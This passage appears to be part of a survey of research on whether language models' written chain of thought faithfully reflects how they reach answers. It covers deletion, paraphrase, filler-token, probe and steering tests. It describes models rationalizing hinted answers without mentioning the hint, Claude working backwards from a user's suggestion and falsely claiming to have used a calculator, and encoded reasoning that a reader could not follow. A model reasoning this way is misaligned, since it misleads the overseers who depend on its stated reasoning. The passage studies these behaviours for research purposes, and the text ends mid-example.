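One of the school maths problems concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A model might write:

1. 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs
2. 9 × 2 = 18 dollars

If someone deletes the first line, the second still contains both the 9 and the 18. If someone deletes the second, the model has only one easy multiplication left. Either deletion would probably leave the answer at $18, so both lines would count as unnecessary, even if the model could not have solved the problem without writing anything.

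The conclusion often remains in the edited reasoning as well. Lanham and colleagues note that their model nearly always stated its answer in the last steps of its reasoning. In Basu and Chakraborty's main medical example, the third of 11 steps mentions a raised count of one type of white blood cell, and the eleventh gives the diagnosis and the letter B. If the third step is deleted, the model can still copy the letter B from the eleventh.

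Several steps may also support the same conclusion independently. If the certificate and the ten years of experience were each enough to recommend B, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both might. Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection. They argue that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, each sufficient on its own, then removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews would require at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd.

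The argument fails because an upper limit on necessity gives only an upper limit on the number of routes. If necessity is at most 1/k, where k is the number of routes, a necessity of 0.1% means that there are at most 1,000 routes, and there could be just two. If two sufficient routes share no steps, removing any one step leaves at least one route intact, so necessity is zero.

If a step is deleted and the model writes new text from that point, it may write the missing step again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) distinguishes sentences that plan what to do next from calculations that the answer requires but that earlier sentences already determine. Such a calculation can look unimportant in this kind of test because the model redoes it after the deletion.

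On school maths, Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 96% with reasoning and 2% without, but deleting a single sentence of the reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. These figures seem to show that the reasoning matters as a whole although no single sentence does, but the 2% may be another scoring problem. Without reasoning, the model also scored only 3% at judging reviews, far worse than guessing, and it scored zero with three differently worded prompts.

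Deletion scores may even be lower for faithful reasoning than for unfaithful reasoning. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) found that the scores correlated negatively with people's judgements of whether chains of thought were faithful. Those judgements might be wrong, since people can't reliably tell from a text whether it is faithful. But the researchers also found a negative correlation when the labels came from experiments with hints, which makes that explanation less likely.

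### Where in the reasoning the influence lies

A model can become much less confident without changing its answer, and a test that records only the answer will miss this. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the change in confidence. They corrupt one step, for instance by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and remove all the later steps. They then compare the model's margin, which is how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the best alternative's:

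influence = 100 × (original margin − margin after corruption) / size of the original margin

If the margin drops from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. Zero means the corruption had no effect, and a negative number means the model became more confident in the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters. They report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the reasoning, after which further steps contribute little or even do harm. Their detailed results are less regular. On school maths, influence peaked at the fifth or sixth of eight steps. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, it peaked at the last step for two of the three models, so no decline could follow. The researchers also acknowledge that a step's figure may be low either because the model doesn't rely on that step or because the steps before it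 were already enough.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) find that newer reasoning models reach a clear point after which further steps don't change the probability of the final answer.

Gemma 2 produced the strangest result. It got 99% of the PrOntoQA puzzles right, but its average influence was −52.5, meaning its margin grew by about half when its reasoning was corrupted. Ye and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was a post-hoc rationalization and interfered with an answer the model had already worked out. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the reasoning made the model less sure of its answer, it did influence the model, though not in the direction the text suggests.

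Confidence can also show how different kinds of model use their reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked the probability of the final answer after every step, on questions about common sense, law-school admissions tests and graduate-level science. They also recorded how often the answer after the reasoning differed from the model's immediate answer:

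| Kind of model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests) | 25% |
| Reasoning | 24% |
| Distilled | 65% |

On most tasks, the instruction-tuned models' confidence hardly changed during the reasoning, which suggests that they were justifying an answer they already had. The distilled models' confidence rose, often sharply at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues infer that these models needed the whole chain. But the last step often states the answer, and when it does, a jump there may show only that the model can pick up the answer from the text.

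The distilled models also did very poorly without reasoning. One with 32 billion parameters got 19% on a commonsense test with five options, about what guessing would achieve, while an instruction-tuned model of the same size got 87%. If a model starts with a guess, most of its answers will change once it reasons. The 24% for reasoning models is also an average over very different tasks. On the analytical problems from the law-school test, reasoning raised the accuracy of one of these models, Qwen3-32B, from 32% to 89%.

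### Planting an argument for the other side

Han and colleagues planted whole arguments instead of single errors. Their benchmark, RFEval, has 7,186 items across seven tasks, and the model answers each item once normally and once with a flawed argument planted. To count as faithful, the model must give reasoning and an answer that agree in both runs, or explain in the text why they differ. The planted argument must also change the position taken in the model's own reasoning or in its answer.

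The researchers count only items where the planted argument opposes the position the model took in its normal reasoning. If the two agreed, the researchers couldn't tell from an unchanged answer whether the planted argument had any effect.

Suppose the hospital inserts an argument for A into the written reasoning of a model that would otherwise recommend B. If the model accepts the argument and recommends A, it passes. If it continues arguing for A but recommends B without explanation, it fails because its text is inconsistent. It also fails if it points out the flaw in the argument and recommends B, because its recommendation is the same in both runs. Failing the model in this last case seems wrong, since it read the argument and answered it.

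Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful by this definition. Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument, so the definition's harsh treatment of models that reject the argument probably accounts for a minority of failures. Qwen3-32B was faithful on 73.3% of items and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 27.5%. Size didn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3 model did better than the smaller one but the larger gpt-oss model did worse. In two model families, versions with added reinforcement learning scored 10 to 14 points lower than versions without it.

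The rates also varied by task, from 24.2% on programming and 28.1% on maths to 70.2% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because a model must correct a wrong step in maths to reach the right answer, and models often do this without mentioning it. On a legal question, a model can often defend either side, so it can follow the planted argument without contradicting itself. The high rate on legal questions may therefore be partly because the models were easy to persuade.

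### Influence without an accurate description

Reasoning that passes these tests may still leave out what shaped it, like the lopsided comparison of the résumés. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The correct answer is 30 cm, but the question includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model might do all the earlier steps correctly, then copy 32 into the last line and give that as its answer without mentioning the hint. If someone changed that line, the answer might well change too. In that case the reasoning would pass the test, but a reader would think the model had made a mistake in addition.

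When Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to their questions, the probability of the hinted answer in small distilled models often rose step by step through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. The text was steering these models towards the answer even though it left out the hint. On science questions where the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, acknowledged the hint, the model's confidence in the hinted answer was already high at the start and barely moved, so the reasoning seems to have had little effect on the answer.

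In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) work out which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measure how much the model's probabilities depend on those steps and how much on others. Suppose the written reasons base the recommendation of B on the supply-chain certificate, but the model's probability of recommending B also depends on a passing remark about B's hobbies. The remark is a hidden influence. If 30% of the total dependence is on steps like this, the unfaithfulness score is 0.3.

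In their experiments, answers that relied more on undeclared steps were more uncertain, but not consistently more or less accurate. A correct answer is therefore not a sign that the stated steps were the ones that mattered. The method also examines only what the model wrote after the question, so it could detect the influence of the remark about hobbies but not that of the order of the résumés.

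## Does the meaning of the reasoning matter, or only its wording and length?

Deleting a step or inserting an error changes both the wording and the meaning of the reasoning, so if the answer then changes, either could be responsible. In a paraphrase test, researchers try to separate the two effects by rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning, then letting the model answer from the new version.

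Wording could matter if a model used details that a reader would overlook. Anthropic researcher Fabien Roger gives an example in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025). A model could record one piece of information by choosing a bulleted list rather than a numbered one, then use that choice later in its reasoning. Researchers call this encoded reasoning. The text would help produce the answer, but a person reading it would not learn how.

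### Rewording the start of the reasoning

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues looked for encoded reasoning, using the same model and eight tests as in their experiments on cutting the reasoning and planting mistakes. They had a language model reword the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the original model continued from the reworded part and gave an answer. They didn't show the rewording model the question, to keep it from steering the argument towards the right answer. They never reworded the whole chain, because the original model could then have copied the answer from the last steps.

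Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tests, and the researchers concluded that the exact phrasing was unlikely to account for the benefit of reasoning. Most of the evidence for this comes from the algebra problems, where reasoning had raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The other seven tests had little or no benefit to lose, because reasoning had added less than 5 points on six of them and lowered accuracy on the seventh.

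### Changing the words and changing the meaning

A model that ignored its reasoning would also give the same answer after the reasoning was reworded. To rule out this possibility, researchers need a second edit that changes the meaning of the reasoning but keeps nearly all the words.

Suppose the model's comparison of the résumés includes the sentence "B has ten years' experience of buying medical supplies." The hospital could change it to "B has spent a decade purchasing medical supplies", which has mostly different words but the same meaning. Or it could change "years" to "days", which alters one word and removes B's main advantage. Each edit may or may not change the recommendation:

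| | "Ten days" changes the recommendation | "Ten days" doesn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| **"A decade" doesn't change it** | The meaning matters and the exact wording doesn't | The model ignores the sentence, or has another way to reach B |
| **"A decade" changes it** | Both matter, or any edit disturbs the model | The wording matters in a way that its meaning doesn't explain |

Lanham and colleagues' algebra results belong in the top left, because planting mistakes in the reasoning changed many answers while rewording it barely affected accuracy. Their results on easy school science questions belong in the top right, because neither edit made much difference. The paraphrase test alone could not have distinguished the two sets of results. The comparison is rough, because they measured changed answers in the mistake test but accuracy in the paraphrase test, and accuracy can stay level while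 answers change.

The right-hand column is also ambiguous because the model can still see the résumés. If it writes that B's résumé actually lists ten years and then recommends B, it has taken the altered sentence into account, even though it rejected it.

### Paraphrase tests on reasoning models

This happened often when von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open-weight models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They used only questions that all the models had answered correctly. They stopped the reasoning at one of five points, made one of seven changes, and had the model continue eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight answers were right.

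The models nearly always passed. On maths, though, rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including a false mathematical fact or a wrong step. The models' continuations suggest that wording didn't matter more than meaning, even though this result resembles the bottom-right cell of the table. After one false fact, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem, so it was responding to what the sentence meant.

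Rewording made this kind of checking rarer. In normal reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 6.8% in the reworded text and 7.6% in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote less, and three of them wrote about 60% less. When the researchers added the word "Wait" after an early rewording, the pass rate on logic problems rose by 3 percentage points, so the loss of doubt probably explains part of the drop in performance.

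von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to style. They compared 100 reworded chains with the originals by hand to check that the content had survived. But "It's 9, but let me check" and "It's 9" arguably differ in meaning, and a reader can see the difference. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a hidden code.

Rewording a model's reasoning while it works may also distract it. In an exploratory test, Roger asked a model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks without rewording them, and its accuracy on maths problems fell by 7%.

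Roger's main experiment avoids this problem by using training. Roger took 10,000 correct chains of thought on maths from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. Roger then trained one copy of the underlying base model to imitate the originals and another to imitate the reworded versions. If the original wording had carried information that the rewording destroyed, the second copy should have done worse, but the two copies had very similar accuracy.

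In the discussion under the article, Roger estimates how much a hidden code could have contributed to accuracy. If rewording destroys a fraction *f* of the code and accuracy falls by *g* percentage points, the code contributed about *g*/*f* points in total. Roger thinks *f* was at least 20%, which would limit the code's contribution to about 7 points (implying that *g* was about 1.4). Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points.

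This estimate assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the damage, but a code that repeated its information could lose a fifth of its signals and still work. Rewording might also translate the code instead of destroying it. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, a model trained on the result could learn the reversed code. Roger told the rewording model to follow standard formatting rules, partly to prevent this.

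The rewording in Roger's experiment also kept the expressions of doubt, and sometimes made them stronger. In one of the published examples, "Actually, hang on" became "This is wrong", although the answer it referred to was right. This may partly explain why Roger found almost no loss of accuracy while von Recum and colleagues found some.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026, and again found similar performance. An online summary of Anthropic's report, *Section 4b*, gives about 86% accuracy on maths with either kind of training.

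These training experiments show that a model can learn to reason in different words about as well as in its own. They don't show whether the original model relied on its own wording, because it never had to answer from the reworded text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes a stricter test, in which a second model rewords the reasoning after every step or every few steps. Rewording it only occasionally would not be enough, because a model could work in code for several paragraphs and then state the result in plain words, which the rewording would preserve. It is unclear whether current models would perform as well under the stricter test. A code based on meanings, such as one in which "good" stood for "bad", could survive even this test, though a model would be unlikely to arrive at an elaborate one by chance.

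A paraphrase test is also more convincing if it can detect a code that researchers know is there. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) created such a case by giving a model a codebook and an example of reasoning written in the code.

### Dots in place of words

Reasoning might also help merely by being long. Each token gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results, whatever the token is. The hospital could test this by replacing the comparison of the résumés with a row of dots. If the model recommended A when it had to answer immediately, but B after either the comparison or the dots, the extra positions would be enough to explain the change.

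Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest of the 100 chains of thought for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the tests, and it fell slightly on two. Roger trained a weaker model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and it did poorly, as it did with no reasoning at all.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* includes a test that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. This removes both its length and its meaning, so the test can't show which one the model needed.

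Dots can help under special conditions. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small model with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three strings of digits in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The strings 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible trios but only 66 pairs. The network can use each dot to add up one pair and look for a third string that completes it. It then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

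On lists of 12 strings, the model was right 100% of the time with dots. Without them, a model trained for five times as long reached 66%, which was close to guessing. The dots contained no information about the puzzle, so a reader could not have learned from them how the model reached its answer.

The model needed particular training to benefit from dots. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written reasoning that listed the sums of pairs. No sum depended on an earlier one, so the network could learn to compute them all in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, it did no better than without dots. When they used written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results, as is usual in human reasoning, the model failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine runs.

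Dots also have a theoretical limit. They let a model do more computation in parallel, but a long enough written chain of thought can solve problems that require many steps in sequence, such as working out whether two points in a large network are connected. The model can start each step from the result it has just written. It can't do this with dots, because they are the same whatever it has computed.

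Pfau and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better on ordinary question-answering and maths tests when given dots, but they warn against assuming the same of larger models. To benefit from dots, a model would have to learn from ordinary text how to work in parallel, and they leave open whether such text contains enough suitable examples.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Irrelevant reasoning can also help. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a step-by-step record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and a correct route. For a second set of models, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

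A model trained on routes alone solved 10.0% of one kind of maze. Adding correct search records before the routes raised this to 79.9%, and adding shuffled records raised it to 83.3%. On another kind of maze, with loops and open spaces, the model trained on correct records solved 56.2% and the one trained on shuffled records solved 89.1%. The models trained on shuffled records learned to write out a search before each route, but those searches were never valid for the mazes being solved.

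Shuffling only a small share of the records lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as more were shuffled. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency mattered more than correctness. *Position* (2025), which argues against describing such text as thinking, reaches the same conclusion.

This is good evidence that written steps can help a model even when their ordinary meaning is wrong, but weaker evidence that the steps were mere padding. The researchers checked whether each written search followed the algorithm's rules, but a model might have used an invalid search in some other way. Replacing a model's search with a different one just before it gave its route would help settle whether it did.

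These models had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens and had never seen ordinary language, whereas chatbots learn from human writing, in which reasoning usually concerns the problem it accompanies. But Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results when they trained Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model, on the mazes. So earlier exposure to language doesn't prevent the effect, at least on this narrow task.

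Many developers reward models for correct answers without checking the reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with the model that had learned from correct records of the second kind of maze. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the validity of its written searches fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the first kind of maze, validity stayed close to 98%, so this training doesn't always make the written steps less valid.

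### Rewording and authorship

Methods that identify a writer by style depend on the features that a paraphrase test tries to remove. If a second model reworded the list of B's qualifications, a comparison of styles might identify that model as the author, but the ten years of experience should still count as much in B's favour, provided the rewording kept the meaning. Changing "ten years" to "ten days" would leave nearly all the evidence of style but remove a reason for choosing B. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) investigates the separate question of whether a model detects that someone has reworded its reasoning.

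## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

The hospital's model might already favour B after reading the résumés, before it writes its comparison. Editing the comparison can only give indirect evidence of this, so researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### Reading an answer from the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, built probes for five small instruction-tuned models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic puzzles, the plausibility of sports statements and the acceptability of social behaviour. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, just before the model began to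 write. They built each probe in four steps:

1. Run the model on 500 questions, let it reason, and record whether it finally answers yes or no.
2. Average the activations at the colon over the questions it answered yes, and do the same for those it answered no.
3. Subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is a direction that points from no to yes.
4. On 500 new questions, measure how closely the activations at the colon line up with that direction. The closer they are, the likelier a yes.

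Suppose the activations were two numbers instead of thousands. If the "yes" average is (3, 1) and the "no" average is (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1). A new question with activations (4, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.76 to this direction. One with activations (1, 3) has a similarity of −0.14, so the model is less likely to answer yes to it.

Cox and colleagues score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The table compares these scores with how much reasoning helped one of the models, Gemma 2 9B:

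| Task | Probe score, across the five models | Gemma's accuracy without reasoning | Gemma's accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.69–0.88 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probes did worst on the logic puzzles, where Gemma gained most from reasoning. One would expect this if Gemma worked out those answers while writing.

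Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) applied probes to hint tests. The probes could predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would argue for the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint.

But a probe can predict an answer that the model hasn't yet reached. One of the anachronism questions has a soldier speaking into an iPhone at Iwo Jima. The activations will probably represent the mismatch between the phone and the battle, and a probe could predict the answer from that alone. Probes can also rely on incidental patterns in the data. Jia and Mu trained a probe to predict whether a model would ignore, correct or follow an error planted in its reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when they replaced keyword-based labels with a language model's judgements, because the old labels had partly reflected the kind of error planted.

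### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations as the model writes:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative α towards no. In the two-number example, setting α to 2 moves (1, 3) to (5, 1). The researchers pushed towards the wrong answer on questions that the models had answered correctly. They report that this changed the answer in more than half of cases.

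That figure means little on its own, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. A model reduced to guessing would change half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. So the researchers also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's. These random pushes changed up to about half the answers, but the probe's direction always worked better, especially in the two largest models.

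After steering, the written reasoning often changed to support the new answer. One model originally wrote that "telling on people" is not appropriate. When steered, it equated this with whistleblowing, called it commendable and answered yes. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. One steered model repeated the given fact that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

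Cox and colleagues emphasise these two patterns, false premises that support the answer and true premises that don't. Neither was the most common result in a sample of 200 steered outputs that they used to check their judge, GPT-5-mini. It put 47 in the first group and 40 in the second, but found that 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. (It gave the same label on a second reading 81.5% of the time.)

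The high number of incoherent outputs matters because it could mean that steering simply damages the model's reasoning, an alternative explanation that the researchers reject. They argue that if it did, random pushes would have worked as well, and that choosing a false premise to fit a conclusion takes intact reasoning. The second argument applies to the whistleblowing case but not to the 108 incoherent outputs.

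The researchers also reject the idea that steering changes the answer by changing the reasoning. The limes example supports them, since the reasoning there still supported the original answer. But where the model invented a premise, that premise may well have helped produce the answer, so steering could have acted both directly and through the reasoning. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have forced that answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest that future work stop steering just before the answer.

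Another possibility is that steering changes what the model believes, and the model then reasons honestly from those beliefs. If steering made the model more sceptical in general, it could judge a plausible statement implausible. The reverse is harder to explain. To judge "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" plausible, the model would have to believe that Messi plays basketball or that football has free throws, and a random change of belief would rarely produce either mistake. Cox and colleagues think the direction represents general concepts, such as "impossible" or "implausible", rather than a statement like "my answer is no". Steering towards "plausible" might then make the model more likely to write a false connection, even if it had not already settled on an answer.

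Other results in the same study show that an early answer can still change. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were almost perfectly accurate, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 14% of answers, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. But replacing it with reasoning for the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78% of answers.

Steering also failed on the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe still predicted its answers well on anachronisms, but pushing along the probe's direction changed hardly more answers than a random push. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. This kind of steering may also be too crude. Jia and Mu found directions that predicted how Gemma 2 would respond to a planted error, but pushing along a single direction didn't change the response at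 any strength they tried.

### When the answer stops changing

Researchers can also test when an answer settles without looking inside the model. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the early-stopping test to reasoning models. They asked for an answer after each sentence of the reasoning to find the last point at which it changed.

Suppose the hospital does this with a comparison of seven sentences. Starting with no reasoning, the model's eight answers are

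A, A, B, B, B, A, B, B

The last change comes after the sixth sentence, so only one sentence follows it. But the single A near the end may be noise. Datta and colleagues also calculate a smoothed version, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared several times in a row. If the threshold is three, the model settles on B after the fourth sentence, and three sentences follow.

For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages cover very different tasks. The table gives the unsmoothed results:

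| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed | Reasoning written after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 42.6% |

The second column seems to cover only questions where the answer changed. Otherwise the figure for choosing a tool would be close to 100%.

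The paper's title fits the choice of tools much better than the maths. The model's first answer changed at least once on four-fifths of the maths problems. Removing all the reasoning lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points on the maths problems and by about 15 points on the multiple-choice questions.

A stable answer isn't always correct. Datta and colleagues also tested the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, where its accuracy was only 5.2%. The answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions, so on many of these it must have been wrong from beginning to end.

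The point where the answer last changes can also be identified only in hindsight. When the model writes its fifth sentence, the sixth could still reveal a mistake. Datta and colleagues describe the text after the last change as possibly "post-decision explanation", but some of it could be checking, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer as it was. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total hasn't changed the answer, but would have if the totals had differed.

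### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, had settled on internally with what their text revealed. The researchers tracked the coming answer with probes and by making the models answer partway through their reasoning. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and name the answer it pointed to, if any.

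On a corrected version of MMLU, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before Gemini could tell the answer from the text. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The two benchmarks differed much less for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

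Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing after it is confident of its answer. The label may be too harsh, because Gemini could decline to name an answer until the text pointed to one. Any writer who already has a view but sets out the considerations first would show a gap between having the view and Gemini naming it.

They also found that some displays of doubt are genuine. Passages in which a model backtracked or suddenly realised something appeared almost only in responses where the probe's confidence also shifted a lot. But the passages and shifts didn't consistently happen at the same moment, so it's unclear whether the passages caused the shifts, reflected them or merely tended to occur on the same difficult questions.

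Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, larger models' answers to the same MMLU questions were generally readable earlier in the reasoning. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy began near chance, and most of the improvement came in the second half.

How much a model relies on its written reasoning seems to depend on whether it already has an answer it is confident in. It may lack one because it doesn't know a fact or because the problem has many steps. Boppana and colleagues suggest that MMLU needs less reasoning because its questions mainly test recall, but Jia and Mu's results on individual MMLU subjects don't fully fit that explanation. Gemma 2 followed planted errors 7.5% of the time on high-school psychology but 53.7% on "global facts", which also largely tests recall.

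### How a first answer shapes the reasons

In Wan, Jia and Li (2025), *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the question is what confidence does to the text itself. Confirmation bias is the human tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. To estimate what a model believes before it reasons, the researchers ask for an immediate answer and record the probability of each option. They measure the strength of the belief by normalised entropy:

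entropy = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where n is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. If the hospital's model gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1, the maximum. With 0.1 and 0.9 it is 0.47, and with 0.01 and 0.99 it is 0.08. A low number means a strong belief.

The main experiment tested Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on commonsense questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning that focused on the option it chose and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the model's first answer.

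These are correlations, and an easy question could produce both a confident answer and a short explanation. Reasoning also did little to correct Mistral when it was confidently wrong, which is stronger evidence. The more confident it initially was in a wrong answer, the more of its errors came from the reasoning itself rather than from a failure to follow it.

The researchers then gave models reasoning written by another model that contradicted their first answer. On the commonsense questions, Mistral followed the other model's reasoning 51% of the time when its belief was strong and 83% when it was weak. A strong belief therefore seems to affect both the reasoning a model writes and how much its answer is influenced by reasoning it is given.

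This is one way in which the lopsided comparison of the two résumés could arise.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Entropy and probes can show that a model has an early answer, but not how that answer enters the reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced this for the trigonometry problem in which Claude worked backwards from a hinted answer of 4. They first trained a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the network, with 30 million components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps from a particular prompt to a particular output, to show which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others. Because these graphs describe the stand-in, the researchers tested them by suppressing the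 same features in the original model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user had suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed that the model got 0.8 for the cosine by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning ended at those instead.

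They compared this with a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate. The graph for that problem showed it working out the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When the user suggested no answer to the cosine problem, Claude appeared to guess, and it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. In these examples, Claude worked backwards only when it couldn't calculate the answer and the user had suggested one.

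The written 0.8 probably helped produce the final 4, because Claude only had to multiply it by 5. If someone had changed it to 0.6, the answer might have become 3. The 0.8 was still a rationalization, since Claude chose it to reach an answer it already had.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. In this case, they also knew what they were looking for, and the method couldn't show why Claude attended to the user's answer. The experiment shows that a model can reason backwards this way, but not how often models do.

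### Does an early answer make the reasons false?

In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that written reasoning can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it. On an easy question, the model may work out the answer internally, then write down that same working. Conversely, if the model encodes its reasoning, the answer could depend entirely on the text but not on the reasons a reader finds there.

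The essay also questions whether a model should always follow its reasoning. If a machine took control of your voice, it could make you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, then let you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you said "French", you would contradict what you had just said, and a test with planted mistakes would count your answer as unfaithful. To pass, you would have to say "Italian", which you know is false.

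An ignored mistake is not always evidence of dishonest reasoning. A model that knows the answer should ignore a slip, though it would be more helpful to point the slip out. Cox and colleagues say of their own results that returning to a confident first answer is efficient when that answer is right, but can lead the model to invent premises or ignore good ones when it is wrong.

An early preference for B therefore doesn't show whether the three qualifications are the real reasons for it. If the model favoured B from the start because of those qualifications, the list is accurate, even if writing it didn't affect the decision. If the model favoured B because B's résumé came first, the list is a rationalization. With access to the activations, the hospital could swap the résumés or remove the qualifications as before, and each time use a probe to measure the model's preference before the written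 comparison begins. The list would be less credible if that preference changed with the order, and more credible if it disappeared when the qualifications were removed.

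## Do the tests measure the model's normal reasoning?

The hospital could edit the written comparison to say that B has never bought medical supplies, but B's résumé would still list ten years of buying them. If the model then goes back to the résumé and recommends B, the hospital learns how the model handles a contradiction. It may learn little about how the model used the original sentence, which didn't contradict the résumé.

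### Changing one number in a sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, looked for this problem in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it sums of two three-digit numbers, which are easy enough that it might not need written working. For 111 + 435, the working adds the second number in parts:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

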